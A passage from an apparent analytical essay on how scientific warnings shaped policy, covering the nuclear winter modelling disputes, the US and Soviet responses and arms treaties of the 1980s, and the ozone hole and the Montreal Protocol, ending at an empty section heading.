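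These results show little sign of a threshold. With 50 million tonnes of smoke, a third as much, the cooling was still about half as large. The calculation above suggests that this is because each layer of soot has less light left to absorb. The first 50 million tonnes would block 39 percent of overhead light, and tripling the smoke would raise that only to 77 percent. Cutting arsenals would therefore reduce the danger gradually, and the first cuts might not help much if the remaining warheads still covered the same cities.

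But Robock and his colleagues did not simulate fires either. They placed the smoke directly in the upper troposphere, where it could easily rise further. This choice later became the main issue in the dispute.

### The dispute over an India–Pakistan war

In 2014 Michael Mills and colleagues repeated the India–Pakistan calculation with another climate model. In their simulation, the Earth cooled by 1.1°C in the first year and by 1.6°C after five years, and the ozone layer was severely damaged. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, simulated the same war with the same climate model but also simulated the fires. They found modest climate changes in the first few years and no nuclear winter in any simulation.

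Scouras and colleagues attribute the difference to how much smoke rose high enough to last, which was much less in Reisner's fires. Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied in 2019 that Reisner's team at Los Alamos had modelled an atypical fire, which had too little fuel to represent the dense cities of India and Pakistan and did not become a firestorm. If they are right about the fuel, Reisner's study underestimates the smoke that would reach the stratosphere.

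Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at Livermore tried to settle the matter in 2020. They also simulated the fires, but their smoke rose higher than in the Los Alamos study and caused more cooling, though the cooling did not last as long as Mills had calculated. Wagman's team then varied the amount of fuel to see how this changed the height of the smoke. That is probably the most useful kind of experiment here, because people can measure the fuel in a city.

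Ross explains the disagreement largely by where scientists work. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found severe effects, while those at the weapons laboratories, which benefit from a nuclear strategy that severe effects would undermine, have questioned them. This is a fair reason for caution, but it doesn't fully explain the disagreement, since the two weapons laboratories reached different results. Groups that favour disarmament have also funded research. Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons, for example, funded one of the India–Pakistan studies.

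### The National Academies report of 2025

The US Congress requested an independent review in its defence act for 2021, and the National Academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* on 25 June 2025. The committee reviewed existing research, did no new modelling and was instructed to exclude radioactive fallout. It proposed four war scenarios for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It assumed that each country would use only half its stockpile, and considered these scenarios more realistic than the tens of thousands of large warheads in many earlier studies. The largest scenario still reaches the top of Sagan's range, though today's warheads generally have smaller yields.

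The committee did not say whether Mills or Reisner was closer to the truth. It judged that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well but know much less about the fires and soot that would cause the cooling, or the effects that would follow. Most studies find that the whole world would cool substantially if fires put a great deal of soot into the upper troposphere and stratosphere, but studies differ on whether fires would do so. Nobody knows how well old city fires represent modern ones, with different building materials and fire safety standards, or whether rubble from the blast would smother the flames or feed them. How much soot rain would wash out is also a "major unknown". The effect on food depends on how farmers, traders and governments react to a sudden cooling, which no model can predict with much confidence.

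These uncertainties add up from one step to the next, so the committee did not assign a specific temperature drop to any of its four war scenarios. It recommended that American agencies have several models run the same cases and compare the results, as climate scientists already do for global warming. It also called for better maps of the fuel in cities and for measurements of smoke from urban fires. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027, the first by the UN since 1988.

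## Nuclear winter: the response in Washington and Moscow

The American government began studying smoke from nuclear war before Sagan told the public about it in October 1983. In *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger (1985), traced this interest to a 1980 theory that dust from a meteor impact had wiped out more than half of all species. The theory led the National Academy of Sciences to ask whether dust from nuclear explosions could also change the climate. An Academy panel met in April 1982, heard about the newly discovered problem of smoke and recommended a full study. In 1983 the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency agreed to pay for the study. Congress had held a hearing in September 1982 in response to Crutzen and Birks's work.

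Scientists at Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, also checked the idea. In August 1983, aware of the TTAPS team's unpublished results, they analysed a war of 5,300 megatons and some 6,300 warheads. They found that smoke could cut the light reaching the Northern Hemisphere by 90 percent or more and cool the continents by up to 30°C. They listed many doubtful assumptions but thought their results were in "qualitative accord" with those of the TTAPS team. Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024) adds that Teller, the laboratory's founder, wanted to refute or weaken the theory but could not rule it out.

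The Defense Department spent $400,000 on nuclear winter research in fiscal 1983, $1.1 million in 1984 and $1.5 million in 1985, and planned to spend $2.5 million in 1986. The Department of Energy spent about $2 million a year. These were significant sums for climate modellers but a tiny part of the Pentagon's budget; SDI alone received about $1.4 billion for 1985. The spending began before the TTAPS paper was published, so the paper did not prompt it, though it may have led to increases.

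Sagan, other researchers and their critics testified to Congress several times in 1984 and 1985. Congress ordered the defence secretary to report by 1 March 1985 on the science of nuclear winter and on what it meant for targeting, weapons purchases, arms control and civil defence. He also had to explain how he would work the results into policy.

Shortly before the deadline, in an 11 February interview included in a Retro Report documentary, Reagan said that many reputable scientists thought a nuclear war would have no winner "because we would wipe out the Earth as we know it". He also called nuclear winter "theoretically possible", according to the National Security Archive. But Scouras and colleagues count him among the officials who used the theory to support what they already believed, in his case that the United States needed SDI.

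### The Pentagon's answer

Weinberger accepted the basic idea. He wrote that scientists broadly agreed on how smoke and dust from a major war could cool the Earth, and NBC told its viewers that the Pentagon had accepted the theory as valid. But he thought nobody could predict the size of the effect, even roughly. He cited a Pentagon-funded study of 3,500 hypothetical targets outside cities, which found that wildfires would produce less smoke than the TTAPS team had assumed, by a factor of more than 30 in July and almost 300 in January. This seriously challenged one part of the calculation, but about 60 percent of the smoke in the team's main case came from cities, which the study did not cover.

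Weinberger then went through existing policies and found that nuclear winter supported nearly all of them.

| Policy | Weinberger's argument |
|---|---|
| Deterrence | The possible climatic effects make it even more important to prevent nuclear war, which requires a strong deterrent |
| New weapons | Accurate missiles can use smaller warheads, and sturdier communications make it easier to keep a war from growing |
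| Arms reductions | Verified cuts by both sides would help, but cuts achievable soon would not make a large war much less destructive |
| Missile defence | Even one layer of defence might limit the climatic effects more than any cuts Moscow was likely to accept soon |
| Civil defence | Changes would be impractical until scientists know more |

He acknowledged that these policies had begun before anyone was investigating severe climatic effects. The warning therefore cannot have caused them, though it gave him another argument for them. He mentioned some new possibilities, such as warheads that burrow into the ground and nuclear explosions at lower altitudes, which might start fewer fires. But lower explosions cause more fallout, and he wanted better information before choosing.

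He also wrote that American strategy did not target civilian populations. Such a strategy could still hit cities, which contain many military, industrial and government targets. A report to the Pentagon that September found that American planners did not consider how much smoke and dust hitting a target would produce, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*. A spokesman for the federal civil defence agency admitted that the agency had not examined the long-range implications.

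The lack of any publicly known change in American targeting is better evidence that the warning had little effect than the government's refusal to disarm. Avoiding the most flammable targets would have been step 3 on the scale, because it would have protected American harvests whatever the Soviet Union did, and it would not have changed the size of the arsenal. War plans are secret, so officials may have made such changes later without outsiders knowing. The public could see only statements and research, which are steps 1 and 2.

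Congress was not satisfied and told the Pentagon to redo its report in 1986. It also passed a law requiring the government to hold talks with the Soviet Union about joint studies.

### The same finding, opposite policies

Weinberger's critics also found support in nuclear winter for policies they already wanted. In March 1985 Representative Timothy Wirth concluded that "we shouldn't build more, but we should build less". In *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter*, a 1991 review of the debate, Rueter and Kalil found this pattern on both sides. Hawks used nuclear winter to argue for limited nuclear strikes, new weapons with milder environmental effects, and missile defence. Doves used it to argue for arms control, disarmament, or a strategy that relied only on the threat of mutual destruction. Rueter and Kalil thought both groups had responded ideologically, and they preferred a "pragmatic Center"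 whose members they considered more flexible.

The two sides could agree about the climate and still disagree about policy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nuclear war would do 100 units of harm directly and 100 more through the climate. If the chance of war is 1 percent a year, the expected harm is 2 units a year. Deep cuts might remove the climatic harm but make war more likely by weakening deterrence. If they raised the chance of war to 1.5 percent, the expected harm would fall to 1.5 units, and the cuts would still be worthwhile. If they raised it to 3 percent, the expected harm would rise to 3 units. A smaller cut that left enough warheads for a nuclear winter would increase the expected harm if it made war any more likely, and the climatic effect would double that increase.

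So a hawk who believed that large arsenals prevented war could reasonably conclude from nuclear winter that the country needed them even more. The important disagreement was about how cuts would affect the chance of war, which no climate model could predict. Unlike the alga in the example of the two navies, which does damage every day that a navy releases it, a nuclear arsenal changes the climate only if somebody fires it. A government that expects deterrence to work can therefore believe the scientists and still see no urgent reason to disarm.

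Scouras and colleagues point out that publicising nuclear winter could either strengthen or weaken deterrence. It should make everyone more afraid of war, but a government that dwells on the danger may also convince its enemies that it would never dare to use its own weapons. This gave US officials a reason to say little about nuclear winter even if they believed in it.

### What Moscow said and did

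In December 1984, American intelligence analysts examined the Soviet reaction in a secret CIA assessment, *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter*. The warning had clearly reached Soviet leaders. Velikhov, who was behind most of the Soviet research, said he had personally briefed the foreign minister, the defence minister and the former chief of the general staff. But the analysts did not expect the research alone to change Soviet nuclear policy. They thought the evidence was not yet convincing and that Soviet leaders could see no response to it in American weapons programmes.

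Weinberger made a similar complaint three months later, writing that if the Soviets thought nuclear winter might affect their strategy, they had hidden it from him. Each government could therefore point to the other's inaction. The analysts also noted that the Soviet Union might suffer more, because winds would carry smoke from Europe and America to Soviet territory faster than smoke from Soviet cities would reach the United States. But Soviet plans relied on striking early and on a massive scale, and the analysts expected Soviet officials to demand an exceptionally high standard of proof before giving up those plans.

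They suggested a way to tell whether the leadership took the danger seriously. Soviet civil defence planners would have to prepare for about a year without normal harvests, so a large increase in food stocks might be an early sign. The American political scientist Leon Goure told Congress that there was no public indication of any influence on Soviet strategic doctrine or civil defence planning. He said that the only policy lesson Soviet sources drew was that war must be prevented, and that the United States should therefore agree to all Soviet arms control proposals. (Scouras and colleagues date his testimony to 1984, but the hearings they cite took place in October 1985.)

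Goure's evidence is useful but limited. It concerns what the Soviet government made public, and Gorbachev had been in power for a few months at most. The CIA analysts admitted that they did not know what Soviet leaders privately thought.

### Did the KGB invent nuclear winter?

Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected to the United States in 2000, claimed that the KGB had invented the theory to keep new American missiles out of Western Europe. In his account, which the journalist Pete Earley published in *Comrade J* (2008), the KGB spread false Soviet findings to peace groups and to *Ambio*, the journal that published Crutzen and Birks's paper.

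The known history of the research contradicts this. *Ambio* commissioned Crutzen in 1981 to write about damage to the ozone layer, and he and Birks began studying smoke when they widened their analysis to include pollution from fires. The TTAPS team had started by studying dust storms on Mars. Soviet research on nuclear winter began only in 1983, and the CIA analysts thought the Soviet scientists had probably obtained their basic data at the meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that April.

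Aleksandrov, the leading Soviet researcher, used a simplified version of an American climate model he had obtained on visits to the United States. Simulating one year took about 40 hours on his Soviet computer and about eight minutes on an American Cray-1. The CIA analysts concluded that the Soviet work came "almost entirely from US ideas, data, and models". Weinberger complained that the Soviets were repeating American analysis back to the Americans. Both the CIA and the Pentagon distrusted Soviet motives and would have benefited from exposing a hoax, but they accused Moscow of copying instead. The weapons laboratory's study is also hard to reconcile with Tretyakov's story.

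Soviet officials did exploit the theory once it existed. According to the CIA analysts, these officials organised a large propaganda campaign aimed mainly at scientists abroad. They hoped these scientists would persuade Western voters and politicians that the American arsenal was too large. Soviet scientists presented nuclear winter in public as certain and severe, but admitted in private that much was uncertain. Aleksandrov testified to the US Congress. The campaign made the warning less credible in Washington, where officials could dismiss it as Soviet propaganda even though Americans had done most of the science.

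### Warheads and treaties

The strongest claims for the warning rest on what happened to the arsenals afterwards.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1981 | Reagan proposes that both sides give up their land-based medium-range missiles |
| 1982 | Crutzen and Birks publish their estimate of smoke; the United States proposes cutting each side's strategic missile warheads by about a third |
| October–December 1983 | The TTAPS team announces and publishes its findings |
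| March 1985 | Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader |
| August 1985 | Gorbachev halts Soviet nuclear tests |
| April 1986 | A reactor explodes at Chernobyl |
| 1986 | The world's nuclear stockpile peaks at roughly 70,000 warheads |
| December 1987 | Gorbachev and Reagan sign the INF Treaty |
| July 1991 | Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush sign the START treaty |
| December 1991 | The Soviet Union dissolves |

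The world total of nuclear warheads kept growing for about three years after the warning, then began a long decline. Most of the growth before the peak was Soviet. The American stockpile had been shrinking since the late 1960s, and Weinberger wrote that the United States had cut its number of weapons by some 30 percent over about 20 years and their total yield by nearly three-quarters. The warning cannot explain the American reductions. The remaining question is why the Soviet Union stopped adding warheads and started to accept cuts.

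The INF Treaty closely followed an American proposal that predated the theory of nuclear winter, so its main idea did not come from the warning. The warning could only have helped persuade Moscow to accept it. START limited each side to 6,000 strategic warheads under the treaty's counting rules, or 12,000 in total. This was a large cut, but the total was still six times the top of the range Sagan had given for his threshold. Neither treaty restricted attacks on cities, which would produce most of the smoke. If fear of smoke had been the main motive, the negotiators would probably have tried to address such attacks.

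### Gorbachev's reasons

The best evidence that the warning mattered is Gorbachev's testimony. He told Salon in 2000 that Russian and American models had shown that a nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter extremely destructive to all life on Earth. He said that knowing this was "a great stimulus to us, to people of honor and morality". Von Hippel, who knew several of Gorbachev's advisers, says in the Retro Report film that Gorbachev "certainly has testified" that nuclear winter increased his concern about war and the arms race.

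This testimony deserves some weight, because Gorbachev made the decisions and the warning could easily have reached him through Velikhov. But he gave it about 15 years later, in answer to a question that compared the nuclear danger with damage to the environment. A leader who had acted mainly for other reasons might well have said the same. A note from a 1985 or 1986 Politburo meeting that gave nuclear winter as a reason for cuts would be much stronger evidence. The regular contacts between Soviet and American scientists also began over missile defence, as von Hippel and his co-author recount in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*.

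Gorbachev gave other reasons to Der Spiegel (2015). He said that without nuclear disarmament, relations with the West would have remained at a dead end, with growing distrust and hostility. Asked about the Soviet economy, he agreed that the burden of the arms race "did indeed play a role". He also mentioned Chernobyl.

Chernobyl can explain only part of Gorbachev's policy. When the accident happened in April 1986, he had already suspended nuclear tests for more than eight months, and in January he had proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. The accident may have made him more determined, since it was a real disaster and not a computer simulation, but it came too late to have given him the idea of disarmament. Economic strain fits the dates better because it existed before he took office, but it had also troubled earlier Soviet leaders, who kept building missiles. Gorbachev's wish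 to end the confrontation with the West is probably the most important of these explanations, and it could have led him to seek cuts even without the research on nuclear winter.

The war scare of 1983 may have influenced both sides. That November, NATO rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Records described in the National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83* show that Soviet military leaders genuinely feared a surprise nuclear attack from the West during this period. Several American officials, including the national security adviser Robert McFarlane, say that learning of this fear helped convince Reagan to pursue diplomacy. Fritz Ermarth, who wrote the early CIA reports on the scare, thinks people greatly exaggerate how close the world came to war, according to The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major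 nuclear war scare*.

The exercise took place within days of the Washington conference on nuclear winter. On 20 November, millions of Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and Sagan appeared in the discussion that followed. Any of these events could have influenced Reagan, so the timing of his turn towards diplomacy does not show which of them, if any, did.

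### What historians and scientists make of it

Robock and Toon, who have both spent much of their careers on nuclear winter, argue that the theory helped end the arms race. They cite Gorbachev's statement and point out that the number of warheads began to fall several years before the Soviet Union dissolved. The Soviet collapse therefore did not cause the decline. But the decline began in 1986, Gorbachev's first full year in power, so its timing fits the other explanations equally well.

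Scouras and colleagues are more sceptical. They find no definitive evidence that nuclear winter had a significant effect on the arms reductions of the late 1980s, and describe the idea that it was a major factor in ending the Cold War as "particularly speculative". Their review covered published studies and some declassified reports, but few sources from inside the Soviet leadership, which would provide the best evidence.

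In *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter*, the historian Paul Rubinson (2014) objects that historians have largely dismissed nuclear winter as a political movement. He argues that it influenced the American debate over nuclear weapons and also resonated in the Soviet Union. His claim is about debate, so it could be true even if the theory led to no cuts in warheads. *A Nuclear Winter's Tale*, a longer account by the historian of science Lawrence Badash, follows the rise and fall of both the research and the political interest. Badash describes how some opponents dismissed nuclear winter as one more horror on a long list.

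That objection helps explain the warning's limited effect. Soviet and American leaders already knew that a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, so many of them thought they had enough reason to avoid one. For Gorbachev, nuclear winter probably strengthened a view he already held. It may have made him somewhat bolder or quicker, but the available evidence does not show that he would have refused the treaties without it.

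### Why official interest faded

Interest in nuclear winter began to fall before the Cold War ended. According to a count by Scouras and colleagues, publications on the subject peaked soon after the TTAPS paper and were down to one or two a year by 1987, while the superpowers still had tens of thousands of warheads. The end of the Cold War in 1991 then made a large nuclear war seem unlikely, and governments moved their research money elsewhere.

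Attention to nuclear winter faded partly because the results of the mid-1980s were milder. Retro Report's film describes how the headlines disappeared as the predictions became less extreme, and von Hippel thinks much of the public concluded that the concern was exaggerated. Some officials remained worried. In 1988 an American interagency study still projected "severe disruption" of food production, processing and distribution, according to the National Security Archive.

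The lack of an acceptable remedy probably mattered more. Few officials thought cuts down to Sagan's threshold would be safe, and officials also doubted that smaller changes to targets or warheads would work. Scouras and colleagues suggest that this made it convenient to question the science instead. In Kingdon's terms, the problem had attention for a few years, but nobody had a solution that both governments would accept. Rueter and Kalil list several notable books on nuclear strategy from 1989 and 1990 that did not discuss nuclear winter, including Weinberger's memoir of his years at the Pentagon.

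Government interest in nuclear winter did not recover much when the danger of war increased again. After research resumed in 2007, foundations and groups favouring disarmament paid for much of it. Congress did order the National Academies study, but Scouras and colleagues think this reflected the concern of a few members rather than of Congress as a whole.

### The new United Nations panel

In 1988 the United Nations accepted without dissent an expert study of the climatic effects of nuclear war, according to *The Scientist*. Ireland and New Zealand proposed a new study in 2024, and the General Assembly voted by a large majority to create an independent panel of 21 scientists. But France, Russia and Britain voted against it, while the United States abstained and China voted in favour.

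China gave up little with its vote, since the resolution did not limit anyone's weapons. The panel is to examine the physical effects of a nuclear war and its consequences for societies, from the first days to decades later, and to publish its report in 2027.

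## The ozone layer and the Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer, the part of the stratosphere that holds most of the Earth's ozone, absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that damages DNA. With less ozone, more people would get skin cancer and many crops would grow badly. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which people used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. In September 1987 two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, and every country has since ratified it.

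### How chlorine destroys ozone

Manufacturers liked CFCs because they were cheap and hardly reacted with anything, so they did not burn, corrode metal or poison people. This stability also keeps them from breaking down in the lower atmosphere, so they slowly drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine atoms.

In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, of the University of Michigan, had worked out that chlorine in the stratosphere could keep destroying ozone for decades. They were studying exhaust from NASA rockets and knew of no large source of chlorine at that height. Molina and Rowland found one. The process takes two reactions:

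| Reaction | What happens |
|---|---|
| Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂ | A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone and leaves ordinary oxygen |
| ClO + O → Cl + O₂ | A loose oxygen atom pulls that oxygen atom away again and frees the chlorine |

The chlorine atom comes out of the reaction unchanged, so it may destroy up to about 100,000 ozone molecules before it drifts down to where rain removes it. Without this cycle, CFCs would be nearly harmless. In the late 1980s the atmosphere contained about three parts per billion of chlorine and roughly 300 parts per billion of ozone, so if each chlorine atom could destroy only one ozone molecule, chlorine would have removed about 1 percent of the ozone.

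### Spray cans and shifting estimates

American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half before their government acted, according to the law professor Cass Sunstein (2007) in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, which compares the treaties on ozone and climate. He points out that skin cancer is easy to picture and that giving up spray cans was no great hardship. In 1977 Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate, without waiting for proof, any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the stratosphere. The next year the EPA banned CFCs in most aerosols, and production of aerosols containing them fell by nearly 95 percent.

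The ban was step 3 on the scale. The United States accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use in the mid-1970s, so cutting its own use made a real difference. Cheap alternatives, such as pumps and other propellants, already existed. The ban did not cover refrigerators and air conditioners, which were harder to change.

An executive at DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, told a Senate panel that the theory was "purely speculative". It did rest on calculations that kept changing. The National Academy of Sciences estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC emissions stayed constant. Its central estimate rose from about 7 percent in 1976 to 16.5 percent in 1979, but it lowered the estimate to 5–9 percent in 1982 and 2–4 percent in 1984. A 1971 study had suggested that each 1 percent loss would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year. At that rate, the 1979 estimate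 implies about 115,000 extra cases a year, and the 1984 estimate implies 14,000 to 28,000.

Estimates of ozone loss changed mostly because chemists kept revising the speeds of individual reactions. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* notes that at least 192 chemical reactions take place in the stratosphere, and that the models were also very sensitive to how fast emissions grew. By 1982, with the estimates falling and Reagan in office, members of the American delegation to international talks were saying they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned.

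American policy changed again in 1983, when the United States asked other countries to ban CFC aerosols. It had already banned them itself, so an international ban would have cost it almost nothing. The European Community refused. Its producers exported large quantities of CFCs, and company executives often sat on official delegations. Richard Benedick (2005), who later led the American negotiators, told the Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that his team once came across an official Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer.

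In March 1985 governments settled for the Vienna Convention, in which they promised to do research, monitor the ozone layer and share information. The convention set no limits on CFCs, but governments agreed to keep negotiating on a protocol that might include them.

### The hole over Antarctica

Two months later British scientists reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay in Antarctica was about 40 percent lower in early spring than it had been in the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish a result so hard to believe. American and Japanese satellites observing the region had not revealed the loss because, according to Benedick, their computers automatically rejected readings so far below what the models predicted.

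Scientists now understand why the models failed to predict the ozone hole. In the Antarctic winter, strong winds circle the pole and trap very cold air, in which icy clouds form. Harmless chlorine compounds react on the cloud particles and turn into forms that destroy ozone once the sun returns. Chlorine had risen to more than three times its natural concentration of about 0.6 parts per billion before anyone could detect an effect on ozone.

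The British team's suggestion that chlorine was responsible for the ozone hole was only one hypothesis in 1985. Other scientists proposed natural causes, such as changes in the winds or in solar activity, although the National Security Archive (2024) writes as if the British paper had settled the matter. Benedick recalls that during the negotiations most scientists considered the hole an anomaly. Thirty years of measurements had shown no significant loss of ozone over the mid-latitudes, where most people live, and the few available measurements of ultraviolet light at the ground showed a slight decrease.

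Scientists had made progress on the wider problem, however. In 1984 NASA and other agencies had brought together about 150 scientists from several countries to assess what they knew about the ozone layer. In 1986 the scientists published three volumes, totaling nearly 1,100 pages, in which they concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large ozone losses. European and American negotiators could now at least argue from the same data.

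### The fight in Reagan's cabinet

Formal negotiations on a protocol began in December 1986. The State Department and the EPA wanted to phase out 95 percent of CFCs. Officials at several other departments thought this was bad policy and bad politics. In February 1987 Paul Gigot, then on a fellowship at the White House, asked in a memo whether the administration had ever decided that the science justified a phase-down. He also pointed out that the administration might end up allied with Germany's Green Party.

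Donald Hodel, the Secretary of the Interior, led the opponents. By spring they were fighting mainly over a more modest plan to freeze CFCs, cut them by 20 percent and later cut them by another 30 percent. Some officials could accept a freeze but no cuts, and Hodel's group particularly opposed the second cut. The Senate voted 80 to 2 to urge Reagan to seek an immediate freeze, a prompt cut of at least half and eventually an almost complete phase-out.

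In May the Council of Economic Advisers, which had been sceptical of regulation, compared the plan's costs and benefits. The National Security Archive first published the council's memo in 2024.

| | American deaths avoided | The Council's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze and 20 percent cut | 992,900 | Benefits are about 100 times the costs |
| Further 30 percent cut | 78,700 more | Also appears justified |

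The further cut would save less than a tenth as many lives as the first measures, probably because the freeze alone would prevent decades of growth in emissions. So the economic case was overwhelming for the part of the plan that was easier to accept, but weaker for the part in dispute. The Council had counted only deaths from skin cancer, though. Including cataracts, non-fatal cancers and crop damage would strengthen the case for both parts.

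Reagan met his advisers on 18 June and wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." By 24 June he had initialled every option that the State Department and the EPA supported. Nobody has found a record of his reasons. Benedick gives much of the credit to George Shultz, the Secretary of State, who had pressed for the decision to go to Reagan, and to a letter that Shultz's deputy sent to the White House on the evening of the meeting. The Archive thinks the economists' study must also have played a major role, which is plausible because the study addressed the opponents' arguments in their own terms and Reagan's own appointees had produced it. Doctors had removed a skin cancer from Reagan's nose in 1985, but nobody knows whether that influenced him.

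### Would it have paid to act alone?

Sunstein argues that the United States had so much to lose from ozone depletion that it would have gained by making the cuts even if no other country did. After the treaty, the EPA published estimates for the period to 2165, in 1985 dollars:

| | Benefits to the United States | Costs to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| All members make the cuts | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
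| Only the United States makes them | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |

On these figures, the benefits of acting alone would have been about 65 times the cost. The estimates give considerable weight to people who would live long afterwards, and different assumptions would shrink the benefits. But acting alone would have been worthwhile even if the estimated benefits were 60 times too high. The Council's memo, which officials had before the decision, supports the same conclusion. If American cuts alone had achieved only a tenth of the benefits estimated in the memo, they would still have been worth about ten times their cost.

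American officials much preferred a treaty to acting alone. They expected that if the talks failed, the courts would force the EPA to restrict CFCs anyway, and American firms would bear the cost while foreign competitors did not. This prospect gave even some reluctant officials and companies a reason to want other countries to join.

### The bargain at Montreal

Negotiators agreed on the treaty on 16 September 1987. The European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union had all resisted the second cut, and developing countries saw little reason to pay for a problem they had not caused. An Indian diplomat had told Benedick early on, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." The treaty included concessions to each of these parties.

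| Problem | What the members agreed |
|---|---|
| Speed of the cuts | Freeze CFCs at their 1986 level from mid-1989, cut them by 20 percent from mid-1993 and by 50 percent from mid-1998 |
| Countries that stay out | Stop importing CFCs from them, and later stop exporting CFCs to them and restrict trade in products that contain CFCs |
| The Soviet Union | Let it add production from factories that it was already building under its five-year plan |
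| Developing countries | Give those that use little CFC an extra ten years |
| Changing science | Have expert panels review the evidence at least every four years |

DuPont had pointed out that manufacturers could move to countries outside the treaty. The trade penalties addressed this weakness by cutting those countries off from the members' markets and supplies, a loss that would grow as more countries joined. The penalties therefore served part of the purpose that inspectors serve in an arms treaty, by making it expensive for a country to take advantage of the others' restraint.

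The reviews mattered because nobody knew whether a 50 percent cut was enough. Once the panels had reported, a large enough majority of members could speed up the existing cuts without sending a new treaty to every parliament. The option to adjust the cuts later made it easier for doubters to sign a modest agreement and for others to accept one they thought too weak.

The treaty was formally an example of step 4, since its members restrained themselves together. For the United States it was closer to step 3, because the cuts were worth making in any case. The Soviet Union, which signed in December, gave up little at first. The main rivalry at Montreal was commercial, between American and European producers. Neither superpower expected CFCs to give it a military advantage over the other, so the treaty is poor evidence that a warning can overcome military rivalry between superpowers.

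### Did the ozone hole force the treaty?

The United States had supported international controls since 1983, and governments had agreed to negotiate a protocol two months before the British paper reporting the hole appeared. This weakens the common claim that the discovery shocked governments into acting, although it came more than two years before the treaty and every delegation knew about it. The negotiations that produced the cuts were also based on global models that could not explain the hole. If Benedick is right that most scientists still considered the hole an anomaly, it cannot have served as proof that CFCs were dangerous.

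British scientists had discovered the ozone hole, and their government had as much reason as any to take it seriously, yet Britain remained among the leading opponents of strict controls. The government evidently cared more about CFC exports than about an unexplained loss of ozone over Antarctica.

The hole did have some effect. Sunstein quotes Maxwell and Weiner's account that the discovery "dramatically transformed the politics" of the negotiations. Images of a hole the size of the United States held the public's attention in a way that model results could not. In 1985 American officials had begun to stress a theory that ozone might collapse suddenly, and the hole made this easier to believe. In 1986 DuPont, which had long opposed further controls, came out in favour of an international freeze, which it called a precaution.

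The ozone hole was a warning that nobody yet understood. It probably made the treaty stronger and brought it forward, but American pressure and the 1986 assessment might well have produced some limits without it. Benedick's account favours his own side, since reaching a treaty without proof is a greater achievement for diplomats, but the order of events supports his main point.

### What the proof of March 1988 changed

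While diplomats were finishing the protocol in Montreal, an international expedition was measuring the ozone hole using a converted spy plane, a flying laboratory and balloons. About two weeks after the signing, the expedition reported high levels of reactive chlorine and the deepest seasonal loss of ozone so far. On 15 March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists set up by NASA, concluded that CFCs and related chemicals were responsible for the hole. It also found that ozone over the populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by a small but significant amount between 1969 and 1986.

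Sunstein includes the panel among the assessments that helped bring about the treaty, but it reported six months after the treaty was signed. It was also too late to influence American ratification, which the Senate had approved unanimously the day before.

The panel did change DuPont's position. On 4 March the company's chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic reductions. On 24 March, nine days after the panel reported, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. It is hard to explain such a quick reversal any other way, since the company had known about the treaty for six months and about possible substitutes for longer.

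Governments soon followed. In March 1989 the twelve countries of the European Community, including Britain, agreed to phase out CFCs. In London in June 1990 the treaty's members replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and gave developing countries ten more years. They also created a fund to help those countries pay for substitutes. It would start with $160 million, or $240 million if China and India joined, and both then did. In 1992 the members brought the deadline for rich countries forward from 2000 to 1996.

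The original treaty would not have saved the ozone layer. Scientists now calculated that the hole would be permanent even if the amount of chlorine in the atmosphere stopped rising. To close it, chlorine had to fall from three parts per billion to two or less. Because CFCs last for decades, emissions at half the old rate would still have raised the concentration. The warning of 1974 and the discovery of the hole in 1985 led to a useful first treaty, but it took the proof of 1988 to produce large enough cuts.

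### Industry's interest in substitutes

A more cynical explanation is that DuPont supported controls because it expected to profit from them. Sunstein finds some evidence for this. DuPont changed its position in 1986, just as American producers were making progress on substitutes. CFCs were not especially profitable, and the American firms thought they could beat foreign producers at making substitutes. European officials suspected that American firms had already developed them in secret.

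This explanation still depends on the warning. The substitutes were more expensive than CFCs, so few customers would have bought them unless governments restricted CFCs, and governments had no reason to do that apart from the danger to the ozone layer. DuPont had scaled back its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when new rules looked unlikely. The warning created a market for substitutes, which DuPont then wanted to lead.

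Substitutes made the warning much easier to act on. Officials who feared losing refrigerators and air conditioning could see a way to keep them, and the largest producer no longer had a strong reason to fight. Without substitutes, the phase-out of 1990 would probably have been slower and full of exemptions, even with the same scientific evidence. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* describes scientists helping to form company policies as well as government ones, so the warning worked partly through industry.

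### Illegal CFC-11 from eastern China

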